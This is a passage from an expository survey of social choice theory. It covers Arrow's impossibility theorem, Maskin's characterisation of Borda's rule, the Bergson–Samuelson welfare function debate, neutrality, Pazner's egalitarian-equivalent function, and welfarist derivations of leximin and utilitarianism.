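Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, makes a stronger claim, that a rational and sympathetic observer has to violate independence. The observer learns only people's orderings, but cares about what each state would be like for them. She therefore considers many scenarios s, each describing how everyone would experience every state, and several scenarios can fit the same profile. Standard assumptions about rational choice under uncertainty let her rank the states at a profile ρ by

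V(x | ρ) = the sum of us(x) over all scenarios s that fit ρ,

where us(x) combines how good she considers x in scenario s with how likely she thinks the scenario is. Pearce assumes that if everyone in a scenario prefers x to y, then us(x) is greater than us(y). It follows that:

1. V gives a complete and transitive ranking at every profile.
2. If everyone prefers x to y at ρ, this is true in every scenario that fits ρ. Every term in the sum is then larger for x, so weak Pareto holds.
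3. If the observer treats people symmetrically, nobody is a dictator, since otherwise everyone would have to be one.
4. By Arrow's theorem, her ranking violates independence.

In a footnote, Pearce applies the idea to the judgement of Solomon. Two women claim a baby, and the king can give it to the first woman, give it to the second, or cut it in half. Each woman most wants the baby herself. If the first would rather give the baby up than have it cut in half, and the second would rather have it cut, Solomon gives it to the first. If their attitudes are reversed, he gives it to the second. Each woman's preference between the first two options is the same either way, so independence would require him to rank those options the same way in both cases.

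This is a good answer to anyone who thinks rationality requires independence. The argument relies mostly on Arrow's theorem, as Pearce admits, but the observer shows that the other conditions can all come from one coherent set of beliefs and values. The argument applies less to elections, where people may accept a cruder use of information in return for protection against vote splitting. Pearce assumes that the reported orderings are honest.

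### Maskin's weaker condition

Maskin tries to keep that protection while letting the social ranking respond to intensity of preference. His modified independence condition requires the social ranking of x and y to be the same in two profiles if each person ranks x and y the same way in both and places the same number of other states between them. In the primary example, nobody puts Rubio between Kasich and Trump, so the modified condition still prevents the reversal. In the Borda example, z moves out from between x and y, so the condition allows a reversal.

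Sen doubted that intermediate options reveal much about the strength of a preference, since many may fit into a small utility gap and none may happen to fall into a large one. Maskin replied that an option ranked between two others indicates a larger gap on average. Suppose a voter's utilities for x, y and z are 10, 6 and 0 in some order, and an outsider considers every order equally likely. If the voter prefers x to y, the gap between them is 10 when z is ranked between them, 4 when z is at the bottom and 6 when z is at the top. The gap is also largest with z in the middle for any other three different numbers, provided that the outsider has no prior reason to treat the options differently.

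Maskin's theorem is about a very large population, modelled as a continuum, whose members rank finitely many states without ties. A continuous social ordering rule meets the following conditions if and only if it is Borda's rule:

- It covers every profile of such orderings.
- It satisfies modified independence.
- It treats people alike, so exchanging their orderings makes no difference.
- It treats states alike, so renaming them only renames the result.
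- It is positively responsive: if x rises against y in some people's orderings, x does not fall against y socially, and a tie turns in x's favour.
- It satisfies ranking consistency: if separate groups would each have the same strict social ranking on their own, the state at the top of that ranking is also top for all the groups together.

Continuity means, roughly, that as the shares of voters change, a social preference cannot reverse without passing through a tie. Weak Pareto and non-dictatorship then follow from the other conditions.

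The majority cycle shows why Borda's rule assigns points as it does. Ann, Ben and Cara's orderings are symmetrical, so a rule that treats all people alike and all projects alike has to rank the three projects equally. Ann and Cara each put the bridge one place above the library, and Ben puts the library two places above the bridge. For the two projects to tie, Ben's two-place preference must offset Ann and Cara's one-place preferences, as it does in Borda's rule. This compares preferences between people, although none of the conditions explicitly involves such a comparison.

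The result depends on ranking consistency, even though the condition looks minor. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructed rules for three candidates that differ from Borda's and still satisfy modified independence, weak Pareto, positive responsiveness and equal treatment of voters and candidates.

The theorem is a strong argument for Borda's rule when there is a short, natural list of options. It is less useful for ranking allocations of goods. If bread and wine are divisible, there are usually infinitely many allocations ranked between any two, so counting them does not measure intensity. A planner could make the list finite, but the ranking would then depend on which allocations the planner included.

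### Which profiles to admit

Arrow wanted an unrestricted domain because society chooses its rule before it knows people's preferences. If something about those preferences is known in advance, he accepted that the rule only needs to cover the profiles that could arise.

The best-known restriction, single-peaked preferences, makes majority comparison transitive. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged along a line so that each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Suppose the town is choosing the size of its park. Ann ranks small first, medium second and large third. Ben ranks medium, large, small, and Cara ranks large, medium, small. Majorities prefer medium to both other sizes, and large to small, so there is no cycle.

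Duncan Black showed in 1948 why this works. With an odd number of voters, none of them indifferent between any two options, one voter's favourite is in the middle when the favourites are arranged along the line. This middle favourite beats any option to its left, because the middle voter and everyone whose favourite lies further right prefer it, and they form a majority. The same argument applies to options on its right. If the winner is removed, preferences over the remaining options are still single-peaked, so one of them beats all the rest, and repeating the argument gives a complete ranking.

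Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that no arrangement of the projects on a line makes the three-person cycle single-peaked. If preferences over three options are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle option last. But Ann ranks the park last, Ben the bridge and Cara the library, so none of the three can go in the middle.

Park sizes are easier to arrange along a single line than distributions of income. Welfare economists usually restrict preferences in another way, by assuming that people care only about their own goods and want more of them. If there is only one good, these assumptions allow only one preference profile. Independence restricts how social rankings may differ between profiles, so it has no effect when there is only one, and Arrow showed that non-dictatorial rankings are then easy to find.

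The difficulty returns with two goods. Arrow considered three ways for two people to divide ten units of each good, here called bread and wine.

| Division | Ann's bread | Ann's wine | Ben's bread | Ben's wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Third | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |

Moving from one division to another always gives each person more of one good and less of the other. If we assume only that Ann and Ben want more of each good, each could therefore rank the three divisions in any order, whatever the other's ranking. If we also make the usual assumption that people like mixed bundles, neither could rank the second division worst, because it gives each of them a bundle halfway between their other two.

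The impossibility survives that assumption too, because other trios of allocations still allow every combination of orderings. Bordes and colleagues describe the method of proof, which Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite introduced in 1979. Arrow's theorem applies to each such trio separately and gives it a dictator. If two trios share a pair of allocations, they must have the same dictator, since two different dictators could disagree about that pair. Chains of overlapping trios then show that the same person is dictator across the economy, and a further argument covers pairs that belong to no such trio.

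Bordes and colleagues treat the standard case of at least two private goods, with or without public goods, and consumers with continuous preferences who want more of everything and like mixed bundles. They exclude allocations that leave someone with no private goods, because of a counterexample Julian Blau published in 1957. With those allocations excluded, a rule for such consumers that satisfies weak Pareto and independence, and does not compare utility between people, still has a dictator.

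## Whether Arrow's theorem rules out the Bergson–Samuelson function

Arrow had an early version of this result about consumers, and he applied it to Bergson. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), he called Bergson's function "mathematically isomorphic" to his own rule when people care only about their own consumption, and concluded that "we cannot construct a Bergson social welfare function". Fleurbaey and Mongin trace the later controversy to this passage. The argument behind it has four steps:

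1. A Bergson–Samuelson function exists for whatever preferences people have, so it amounts to a social ordering rule.
2. It satisfies the Pareto principle and uses only individual orderings.
3. It satisfies independence.
4. By Arrow's theorem, it has a dictator.

Bergson and Samuelson agreed that a Paretian function could be based on individuals' preference orderings alone. The best-known defence of their function against Arrow's theorem was that it applies to a single profile of preferences, while the theorem concerns rules that cover many profiles. A better reply is that the function need not satisfy Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

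### One profile or many

Ian Little made the one-profile reply to Arrow's theorem in 1952, and Samuelson argued for it from 1967. A Bergson–Samuelson function ranks states for a society whose preferences are already given, and Arrow's independence condition has no effect when there is only one preference profile.

Sen found a weakness in this reply. Samuelson had said that the given profile could be any profile. If so, every profile has a Bergson–Samuelson function, and together these functions form a social ordering rule with an unrestricted domain. Samuelson was really denying that the rankings for different profiles must be consistent with one another. Arrow made the same point in 1983. Fleurbaey and Mongin agree, and call the objection about the number of profiles a "red herring".

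Meanwhile, other theorists had tried to answer Samuelson on his own terms. Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, and independently Parks (1976), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Fixed Preferences*, proved that a dictator can appear even if preferences never change. Pollak (1979), in *Bergson-Samuelson Social Welfare Functions and the Theory of Social Choice*, gave the neatest version. For one fixed profile over at least three states, these conditions together imply a dictator:

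- The social ranking is complete and transitive.
- Weak Pareto holds.
- Neutrality holds: if everyone ranks x against y the same way they rank z against w, then society does too.
- The profile is varied enough: every possible pattern of individual orderings over three states occurs somewhere among the actual states.

For Ann, Ben and Cara there are 2,197 such patterns, the number in Samuelson's remark, and the single profile has to contain all of them in different trios of states. The possible divisions of a box of 100 chocolates are enough for this if some chocolates can go to waste. Ann will rank three divisions in a particular order if she gets 30 chocolates in the first, 20 in the second and 10 in the third, with equal amounts for ties. Ben and Cara can get 10, 20 or 30 in whatever order their own rankings require.

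The impossibility also holds with less variety. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Feldman and Serrano (2008) show that a society of two people needs only one trio of states, in which both prefer x to y but disagree about x and z and about y and z. For larger societies, they strengthen neutrality so that a state that beats another with some people's support also beats any rival against which it has at least as much support and no more opposition. They then need a suitable trio only for each decisive group of two or more people. Three people and three states can be enough, whereas Parks's version needs at least 27 states.

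A "dictator" here is someone whose strict preferences match the social ranking at the one profile under discussion, which is a weaker condition than in Arrow's theorem. If everybody has the same preferences, everybody is a dictator. Feldman and Serrano note that their variety conditions exclude this harmless case.

The single-profile theorems differ from Arrow's theorem mainly in that they assume neutrality. Suzumura (2019), in *Reflections on Arrow's research program of social choice theory*, stresses that Arrow instead derived a form of it. The single-profile theorems are therefore only as persuasive as the neutrality assumption.

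### From neutrality to a dictator

Samuelson complained that dictatorship "transparently follows" from neutrality. He supported this with a two-person diagram that Fleurbaey and Mongin later simplified. In one such diagram, Ann's utility is on the horizontal axis and Ben's is on the vertical, with three states at z = (5, 5), c = (7, 3) and d = (6, 2).

1. Ann prefers both c and d to z, and Ben prefers z to both. By neutrality, society ranks c against z the same way it ranks d against z.
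2. Neither comparison can be a tie. If c and d both tied with z, they would tie with each other, but Ann and Ben both prefer c to d.
3. So either c and d both rank above z, as Ann wants, or both rank below it, as Ben wants.
4. Whoever wins here wins every other strict disagreement too, by neutrality. Where the two agree, the Pareto principle gives both what they want.

Feldman and Serrano use strict Pareto to cover pairs of states where one person is indifferent. They also point out that the diagram rests on the assumption that states like c, d and z exist, which is their variety condition for two people.

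If neutrality leads so quickly to a dictator, it needs a strong defence. Samuelson tested it in 1977 with an example about dividing 100 chocolates. Suppose Ann has all of them, and an observer thinks it would be better to give one to Ben. Ann prefers the original division and Ben prefers the change. They disagree in the same way about giving Ben the whole box, so neutrality requires the observer to consider that an improvement too. Anyone who thinks an equal split is better than a 99–1 split, whoever gets the 99, violates neutrality, because they side with Ben when Ann has 99 and with Ann when Ben has 99.

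David Mayston had published a harsher example in 1974.

| State | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | starving | well fed |
| x2 | well fed, with £1 less than in x3 | well fed, with £1 less than in x1 |
| x3 | well fed | starving |

Ann ranks x3 first, x2 second and x1 third, and Ben's order is the reverse. An observer who ranks x2 above x3 is willing to take £1 from Ann to save Ben from starvation. Under neutrality, the observer must then also rank x1 above x2, because Ben again prefers the first option and Ann the second. The observer must therefore let Ann starve to give Ben an extra £1, and cannot consider what is at stake for Ann.

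Feldman and Serrano do not think the chocolates are a compelling reason to give up neutrality. Society could regard all the divisions as equally good, contrary to the instincts of "the chocolate redistributionist", and neutrality would then cause no problem. But this works only if every division uses all the chocolates. If some can be wasted, Ann and Ben could have 50 each, or 70 and 30, or 60 and 20. If society treats every disagreement as a tie, both unequal divisions tie with the equal one, and therefore with each other, although Ann and Ben both prefer 70 and 30 to 60 and 20.

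Their other reply is better. Majority voting is neutral, and so is any procedure that counts who prefers what but not how strongly. Neutrality can be attractive when a procedure should not favour any option in advance, but people don't always want it in collective decisions. Pollak observed that if some jurors can elect a foreman over the opposition of the rest, then under neutrality the same jurors can convict the defendant over that opposition too.

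### Do ordinal preferences imply neutrality?

These examples would not help Bergson and Samuelson if their own theory contained neutrality. Parks argued that it does, because he thought neutrality followed from using only individual preferences to determine W. He took no position on whether neutrality is reasonable.

His version of this requirement is that if W ranks one list of utilities above another, it must still do so after any increasing relabelling of each person's utilities. Consider the lists (2, 6) and (4, 2.5). A relabelling can turn the first person's 2 and 4 into 1 and 9, and the second person's 6 and 2.5 into 9 and 8. W must then rank (1, 9) against (9, 8) as it ranks (2, 6) against (4, 2.5), even though the first person now gains much more and the second loses much less. The ranking can therefore depend only on the direction of each person's gain or loss, a property called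 neutrality.

The mistake is to hold W fixed. Samuelson's relabelling rule changes W along with the utilities. As the earlier example showed, keeping the old formula after relabelling can change the social ranking even though nobody's preferences have changed. Bergson and Samuelson require that, for each choice of utility functions, some W represents the same E. Parks asked for one W that works for every choice, a much stronger requirement.

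Kemp and Ng changed their defence of neutrality several times. In 1976 they presented it as one of several "reasonable" conditions. After Samuelson's chocolate example, they said only that it expressed "the requirement that only individual orderings count". In 1982 they published what they called the missing proof, deriving neutrality from ordinal utility and "individualism". But they had included independence in individualism because they considered it "extremely reasonable", whereas Samuelson had meant only the Pareto principle.

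Fleurbaey and Mongin show that ordinal utility and the Pareto principle are not enough without this addition. The usual derivation extends society's ranking of x and y to z and w by using other profiles, in which everyone is indifferent between x and z and between y and w. These other profiles are not available when there is only a single profile. With many profiles, ordinal utility does not supply independence, because it only requires that relabelling a profile's utilities leave that profile's social ranking unchanged. It doesn't connect the rankings of profiles with different preferences.

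Neutrality also discards information that the orderings contain. Mayston gave an example with two people and four states:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | x | z | w | y |
| Ben | w | y | x | z |

Suppose Ann ranks four alternatives x, z, w, y from best to worst, Ben ranks them w, y, x, z, and society ranks x and y equally. Ann prefers x to y and z to w, and Ben disagrees with her about both pairs, so neutrality requires society to rank z and w equally too. But both of them prefer w to y and x to z. Since x and y tie, the Pareto principle and transitivity put w above z, which contradicts neutrality. In Ann's ranking z and w lie between x and y, while in Ben's they lie outside x and y, so Ben's preference between z and w spans more of his ranking than Ann's does of hers.

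Kemp and Ng thought that an ordinal approach excludes such comparisons by definition. But relabelling the utilities cannot change which states lie between which others, so this information is ordinal. There may be ethical reasons to ignore it, but there may also be ethical reasons to adopt Maskin's weaker independence condition, which uses it.

### A function that uses only orderings

Samuelson could have settled the question of existence with an example. He sketched one in 1977, thirty years after *Foundations*, but only as a rough diagram. Fleurbaey and Mongin give an explicit function of this kind, E*, based on a suggestion by Pazner.

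Let Ω be the total bundle of goods available. For each person i, find the fraction λi of Ω that i finds exactly as good as their own bundle in state x. Then

E*(x) = the lowest of λ1(x), ..., λn(x).

The definition assumes that people have continuous preferences over their own goods and want more of everything.

Suppose Ann and Ben share ten loaves and ten bottles of wine, and both value one loaf at three bottles. The whole stock is then worth 40 bottles to each of them. Eight loaves and two bottles are worth 26, so a person with that bundle has a fraction of 26/40, or 0.65. The table compares two allocations, first for these bread-lovers and then for wine-lovers, who value one bottle at three loaves.

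| | Ann's loaves and bottles | Ben's loaves and bottles | Bread-lovers: Ann, Ben | E* | Wine-lovers: Ann, Ben | E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 8 and 2 | 2 and 8 | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.35 |
| y | 7 and 1 | 3 and 9 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.25 |

E* has the properties that its critics thought impossible to combine:

- It is ordinal. The fractions depend only on which bundles each person finds equally good, so relabelling utilities has no effect. If the fractions themselves serve as utilities, W picks the smaller number. If Ann's utility is the square of her fraction instead, W has to become the smaller of √uA and uB.
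- It satisfies weak Pareto and Pareto indifference. If everyone strictly prefers one allocation to another, every fraction is higher there, including the lowest. If everyone is indifferent, all the fractions are the same.
- It is anonymous, because the lowest fraction counts in the same way whoever has it. Nobody is a dictator.

Ranking allocations by the lowest fraction does not satisfy strict Pareto, which Samuelson wanted, because giving more to someone who isn't worst off leaves the lowest fraction unchanged. Multiplying the fractions instead satisfies strict Pareto as long as everyone has something, and it ranks x and y the same way as E* for both sets of tastes.

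E* violates independence. Ann has more of both goods in x than in y, and Ben has more of both in y than in x. Ann therefore prefers x and Ben prefers y whether they both love bread or both love wine, so independence requires the same social ranking in both cases. But E* ranks y higher when they love bread and x higher when they love wine. This is reasonable because in x Ann has most of the bread and Ben has most of the wine. Moving from x to y transfers a loaf and a bottle from Ann to Ben, which helps the worse-off person if both love bread but takes from the worse-off person if both love wine.

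Neutrality fails even if both people are always bread-lovers. In the original pair, E* ranks y above x, which matches Ben's preference but not Ann's. If we swap Ann's and Ben's bundles in both allocations, E* still ranks the new version of y higher, but now Ann prefers it and Ben does not.

Kemp and Ng objected that Samuelson's function needed more information than orderings provide. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin, Kemp and Ng had mistaken a measurement of physical goods for a measurement of utility. A fraction of 0.35 is an amount of bread and wine, and an observer could find it by asking Ben what share of the total he would accept in exchange for his bundle. The fraction doesn't mean that Ben gets less satisfaction than Ann. E* compares people by their economic positions, as Bergson did in 1938.

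### Egalitarian equivalence and the choice of yardstick

E* also connects Bergson and Samuelson's work with the theory of fair allocation. In 1978, Pazner and David Schmeidler called an allocation egalitarian-equivalent if there is one bundle that everyone finds exactly as good as their own. In the standard economic setting, an allocation that maximises E* is both egalitarian-equivalent and efficient.

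Suppose Ann is a bread-lover and Ben a wine-lover. E* is highest when Ann gets all the bread and Ben all the wine. Each finds their share as good as 7.5 loaves and 7.5 bottles, which is three-quarters of the total. An equal split of both goods would give each only half the total.

The result depends on measuring bundles against the total stock. An observer could instead measure them in loaves alone. Ann's ten loaves would then count as ten, but Ben's ten bottles would count as 30, because he regards a bottle as worth three loaves. To raise the lower figure as far as possible, the observer would leave Ann all the bread and give her six of the ten bottles. Ann's bundle and Ben's remaining four bottles would then each be worth 12 loaves to their owners.

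For these tastes, the second function is as ordinal, Paretian and anonymous as E*. It also picks an efficient, egalitarian-equivalent allocation, but one much better for Ann. The orderings do not determine which yardstick is fairer, so the observer needs an ethical reason for choosing one. Bergson meant his "rule of equity" to provide this reason, but he did not say what the rule should be. Fleurbaey and Mongin look to theories of fairness for one.

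### The function in the textbooks

The critics had better grounds for their view than the mistake about W suggests. In 1977 Sen distinguished two readings of the formula E = W(U1, ..., Un). If W takes whole utility functions as inputs, the social ranking can respond to anything in them. Sen argued that if W takes only the utility numbers in each state, the result is welfarism, the view that one fixed ordering of utility vectors ranks the states, whatever the profile. Arrow's problem then returns unless people's utilities are comparable. Sen thought *Foundations* supported the second reading. Kevin Roberts likewise assumed in 1980 that most Bergson–Samuelson functions use a single W.

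Fleurbaey and Mongin reply that W can take numbers as its inputs and still change when the profile changes. That is correct for the function as Bergson and Samuelson defined it, though Samuelson's own remarks about comparing utility made the other reading easy to adopt, and many economists did. In their 1980 textbook, Angus Deaton and John Muellbauer assume that utilities are fully comparable and conclude that it is "not very useful" to define Bergson–Samuelson functions over ordinal utilities.

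The critics' conclusion holds for a function with a fixed formula, such as the sum of utilities. Someone who applies the same formula at every profile has to compare people's utilities in some way or accept a dictator. The conclusion doesn't apply to E* because its formula is fixed only for the fractions, and a person's preferences determine those fractions.

Arrow eventually accepted that Bergson's function exists, and in 1983 he agreed with Samuelson that rumours to the contrary were "quite confused". He gave the formula for changing W along with the utilities and completed Samuelson's example, using a sum where E* uses the lowest value. He did not say whether such a function should satisfy independence.

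### Independence as a value judgement

Samuelson at first attacked neutrality but praised independence as a plausible condition for Arrow's political problem, even though Arrow's proof uses independence to derive neutrality. He did not reject independence for welfare economics until 1987, when he wrote that third states "force themselves legitimately into our binary choices". His example was the division of apples, but with a single good the usual assumptions allow only one preference profile, so an ordinal function satisfies independence automatically. The conflict arises only with at least two goods, as in the table of bread and wine.

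Also in 1987, Kemp and Ng argued that independence is compelling once states are fully described. If it matters whether candidate C is available, the options should be "A with C around" and "B with C around". They even said that "to understand independence is to accept it". But a fuller description does not make other preferences irrelevant. If everyone's tastes were added to the descriptions of x and y in the table, Ann would still prefer x and Ben would still prefer y. Under independence, the social ranking still could not depend on whether they love bread or wine.

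Independence does have the practical advantage that a planner can rank two allocations by asking people only about those two, while E* requires each person to compare their bundle with shares of the total. Pazner's weaker condition limits this burden by also allowing questions only about the options each person finds exactly as good as one of the two allocations. E* satisfies this condition.

Arrow's challenge also goes beyond the question of existence. Suzumura contrasts Samuelson, who took the welfare function as given "without inquiring into its origins", with Arrow, who asked how a society could construct its ranking from its members' values. A society looking for a way to do this has good reason to want some consistency across profiles. E* provides some, since it applies the same definition to every profile of the kind it covers. It is therefore a social ordering rule in Arrow's sense,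 and it avoids a dictator by giving up independence.

Pearce questions Arrow and Samuelson's shared assumption that orderings contain enough information to judge social welfare. Leaving people's experiences out of the theory, in his words, would "kill the subject by cutting out its heart". E* is open to this objection because Ben's fraction does not reflect how little satisfaction he may get from any amount of bread and wine.

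An observer who accepts that only individual orderings count as information must still decide whether to accept independence. If she accepts it, she must rank x and y the same way for bread-lovers and wine-lovers, and across all profiles she can avoid a dictator only by giving up another of Arrow's conditions. If she rejects it, she can use E* or a similar function, but she has to explain why Ben's claim to a loaf and a bottle should depend on how he ranks bundles that nobody is offering him.

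## Comparing people's welfare and the shape of the function

The observer can also keep independence and use more information than people's orderings. In the framework Sen proposed in 1970, a rule assigns a social ordering to every profile of utility functions, so the social ranking may depend on the size of people's utilities as well as on their preference orderings. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider using this richer information the most promising way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result.

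### What the numbers mean

An observer who assigns a utility of 10 to Ann and 2 to Ben may mean that Ann is much better off, only that she is better off, or nothing about how the two compare. An invariance condition specifies which comparisons the social ranking can use by listing the changes to the utility functions that must leave the ranking unchanged. The more changes it lists, the less information the ranking can use. The table gives the main cases that d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) discuss in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*.

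| What the observer can compare | Changes that make no difference | A statement the observer can use |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own states only (ordinal non-comparability) | A separate increasing transformation for each person | Ann is better off in x than in y |
| Levels | One increasing transformation for everyone | Ann in x is better off than Ben in y |
| Differences | Multiplying all utilities by one positive number and adding a separate number for each person | Ann gains more from x than Ben loses |
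| Levels and differences | Multiplying all utilities by one positive number and adding one number for everyone | Both of the previous two |
| Ratios, with positive utilities | Multiplying each person's utilities by a separate positive number | Ann's utility is twice as high in x as in y |

Comparing welfare levels between people adds a lot of information. With three people, three states and no ties, there are 6³ = 216 possible sets of separate individual orderings, but 9! = 362,880 possible rankings of all nine combinations of a person and a state.

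### One ordering of utility vectors

A utility vector lists everyone's utility in one state. Pareto indifference and a weaker form of Arrow's independence condition together reduce the problem of ranking states to ranking these vectors. The weaker condition requires society to rank states x and y the same way in two profiles if each person's utility from x is the same in both, and so is each person's utility from y. Arrow's condition amounts to this one plus ordinal non-comparability.

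d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, derived the reduction from this form of independence and strict Pareto with Pareto indifference, and later versions need only the indifference part. If there are at least three states and the rule covers every profile of utility functions, one fixed ordering of utility vectors determines the social ranking at every profile. This is welfarism. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, give a short proof. Suppose that x gives the vector u and y gives v in one profile, while z gives u and w gives v in another.

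1. Take a third profile in which x and z both give u, and y and w both give v.
2. By independence, x ranks against y in the third profile as it did in the first.
3. By Pareto indifference, x ties with z and y ties with w in the third profile. So z ranks against w as x ranks against y.
4. By independence, z ranks against w in the second profile as it does in the third.

The ranking of u and v is therefore the same whichever states and profile produce them. If the two pairs of states overlap, the proof needs an extra state and a few more profiles. The ranking of vectors is also transitive, because for any three vectors there is a profile that assigns them to three states.

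Charles Blackorby, David Donaldson and John Weymark noted in 1990 that for a single profile, Pareto indifference alone gives an ordering of utility vectors. This ordering could rank vectors by the sum of utilities at one profile and by the lowest utility at another, as the Bergson–Samuelson W allows. Adding independence forces W to be the same at every profile.

Welfarism judges a state only by people's utilities, so it ignores facts such as whether anyone's rights were violated. Hicks coined the word in 1959 to criticise the view, and Sen came to reject it too. Blackorby and colleagues answer by defining well-being broadly enough to include liberty, autonomy and health. d'Aspremont and Gevers point out that the numbers assigned to people could measure their opportunities instead of their utilities. This makes the mathematics more widely useful, but when the numbers measure opportunities,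 the Pareto conditions no longer guarantee that society follows a unanimous preference.

Kevin Roberts showed in 1980 that much of the result holds without Pareto indifference. Given weak Pareto, independence and a continuity condition, there is a continuous ordering of utility vectors whose strict rankings society always follows. Other features of the states can affect society's ranking only when that ordering gives a tie. *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem* (Hammond 2023) corrected the continuity condition.

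### Three formulas and one example

Suppose state x gives Ann a utility of 10 and Ben 2, while state y gives them 5 each. The table ranks the states by the sum, the minimum and the product of the utilities, first with these numbers and then after three changes. Each cell gives the better state and the two scores, higher first.

| Change | x | y | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
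| None | (10, 2) | (5, 5) | x, 12 to 10 | y, 5 to 2 | y, 25 to 20 |
| Triple Ben's utilities | (10, 6) | (5, 15) | y, 20 to 16 | x, 6 to 5 | y, 75 to 60 |
| Add 10 to Ben's utilities | (10, 12) | (5, 15) | x, 22 to 20 | x, 10 to 5 | x, 120 to 75 |
| Take natural logarithms of all utilities | (2.30, 0.69) | (1.61, 1.61) | y, 3.22 to 3.00 | y, 1.61 to 0.69 | y, 2.59 to 1.60 |

Tripling Ben's utilities reverses the ranking by the sum and by the minimum, but not by the product. Adding 10 to Ben's utilities reverses the ranking by the minimum and by the product, but not by the sum. Taking logarithms of both people's utilities reverses only the ranking by the sum. The ranking by the product stays the same under logarithms only by luck, since adding 10 to both people's utilities would reverse it, 240 to 225. An observer who can compare only utility levels between people therefore cannot use the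 sum, and one who can compare only utility differences cannot use the minimum.

### Orderings alone

Transforming Ann's and Ben's utilities separately can change the ranking given by each of the three formulas. According to the version of Arrow's theorem in d'Aspremont and Gevers, a rule that covers every profile and satisfies independence, weak Pareto and ordinal non-comparability has a dictator. Because one ordering of utility vectors now applies at every profile, Parks's relabelling argument shows that the ranking can depend only on who prefers which alternative. This leads to a dictator, as in the two-person diagram.

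Measuring each person's strength of preference separately does not help. Economists can use Ann's choices between lotteries to construct a utility function that is unique except for its zero and unit. But multiplying by 200 and subtracting 1,000 changes only the zero and unit, and it turns her utilities of 5 and 10 into 0 and 1,000. Under independence, the social ranking of x and y depends on only two numbers per person, their utilities from x and y. Changing the zero and unit can turn these into any other two numbers in the same order.

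Letting the ranking of x and y depend on utilities in a third state makes no difference, as d'Aspremont and Gevers showed in 1977. If the ranking of any three states depends only on utilities in those three, then the utilities in x, y and z determine how x ranks against y, but so do the utilities in x, y and w, so neither z nor w can affect that ranking. The same holds for any fixed number of states smaller than the total, so a rule such as Borda's has to take every state into account.

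### Comparable levels

An observer who can compare levels can identify the worst-off person in each state. The maximin rule ranks states by that person's utility:

W(u1, ..., un) = the lowest of u1, ..., un.

Roberts and Louis Gevers found that if a continuous ordering of utility vectors compares only utility levels, treats people alike and satisfies weak Pareto, it must judge each vector by the utility at one fixed rank, for example the lowest, the median or the highest. Only maximin remains if we also require that transferring utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, never makes things worse. If the rule followed any rank above the lowest, a transfer from the person at that rank to someone below could lower the score.

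Maximin ranks (5, 5) and (5, 8) equally, which violates strict Pareto. Leximin avoids this by comparing the second-lowest utilities when the lowest are equal, then the third-lowest, and so on. But leximin is not continuous. It ranks (2 + ε, 3) above (2, 10) for any positive ε, but at ε = 0 the ranking reverses.

In 1977, d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that leximin is the only rule on the full domain that uses nothing but levels and satisfies:

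- Independence, strict Pareto and Pareto indifference.
- Anonymity: exchanging people's utility functions makes no difference.
- Separability: the utility level of people who are indifferent between all the states makes no difference.
- Minimal equity: the rule is not leximax, which works like leximin but starts from the best-off person.

The main step concerns two people, Ann and Ben. Moving from (10, 2) to (9, 3) helps Ben, who is worse off throughout, at Ann's expense, and so does moving from (10, 2) to (4, 3). An observer who sees only levels cannot tell these moves apart, because the four numbers come in the same order in both. Society must therefore treat the moves alike. It cannot be indifferent to both, since strict Pareto ranks (9, 3) above (4, 3), so it must approve both or reject both. The same reasoning covers every conflict of this form, so society either always favors the worse-off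 person or always favors the better-off one. Separability extends the argument to larger groups by removing the influence of uninvolved people.

Under leximin, the smallest gain to Ben therefore justifies any loss to Ann that leaves her better off than him. The theorem is a weak argument for this priority because its information condition already rules out considering the size of gains and losses. In 1976, Peter Hammond derived leximin on purely ethical grounds, without any invariance condition. He assumed directly that the worse-off person's interests prevail in every such two-person conflict, and combined this with independence, strict Pareto with Pareto indifference, and anonymity. People who reject the priority will also reject his assumption about these conflicts.

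### Comparable differences

If the observer can compare gains and losses but not levels, the same basic conditions lead to the sum:

W(u1, ..., un) = u1 + ... + un.

d'Aspremont and Gevers derived this in 1977 from independence, strict Pareto with Pareto indifference, anonymity and comparable differences, using a proof that John Milnor had devised for decisions under uncertainty. Once the problem is one of ranking utility vectors, weak Pareto is enough. The method shows why (10, 2) must tie with (6, 6):

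1. By anonymity, rearrange each vector from lowest to highest. This gives (2, 10) and (6, 6).
2. Adding or subtracting a separate number for each person makes no difference, so subtract 2 from the first position in both vectors and 6 from the second. This gives (0, 4) and (4, 0).
3. Rearrange again. Both vectors are now (0, 4), so the original vectors tie.

Weak Pareto ranks (6, 6) above (5, 5), so x ranks above y. The same steps reduce any two vectors with equal sums to the same vector. Continuity and strict Pareto without anonymity give a weighted sum with a fixed positive weight for each person. When people can make payments, their valuations in money give these sums a common unit.

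The sum of utilities ignores how utility is distributed. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, points out that it ranks utilities of 101 and 0 above 50 and 50. The sum can still favour equal incomes if an extra dollar adds less to the utility of the rich. But if the observer can't compare utility levels, they can't tell who is worse off, so the ranking must be indifferent to inequality in utility itself.

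### Comparing both

d'Aspremont and Gevers thought it natural to allow both comparisons once an observer makes any. The sum has a second defence here. Eric Maskin proved in 1978 that for three or more people it is the only ordering of utility vectors that satisfies continuity, anonymity, strict Pareto and separability when levels and differences are both comparable. Blackorby and colleagues divide the argument into two parts. The first four conditions imply that

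W(u1, ..., un) = g(u1) + ... + g(un)

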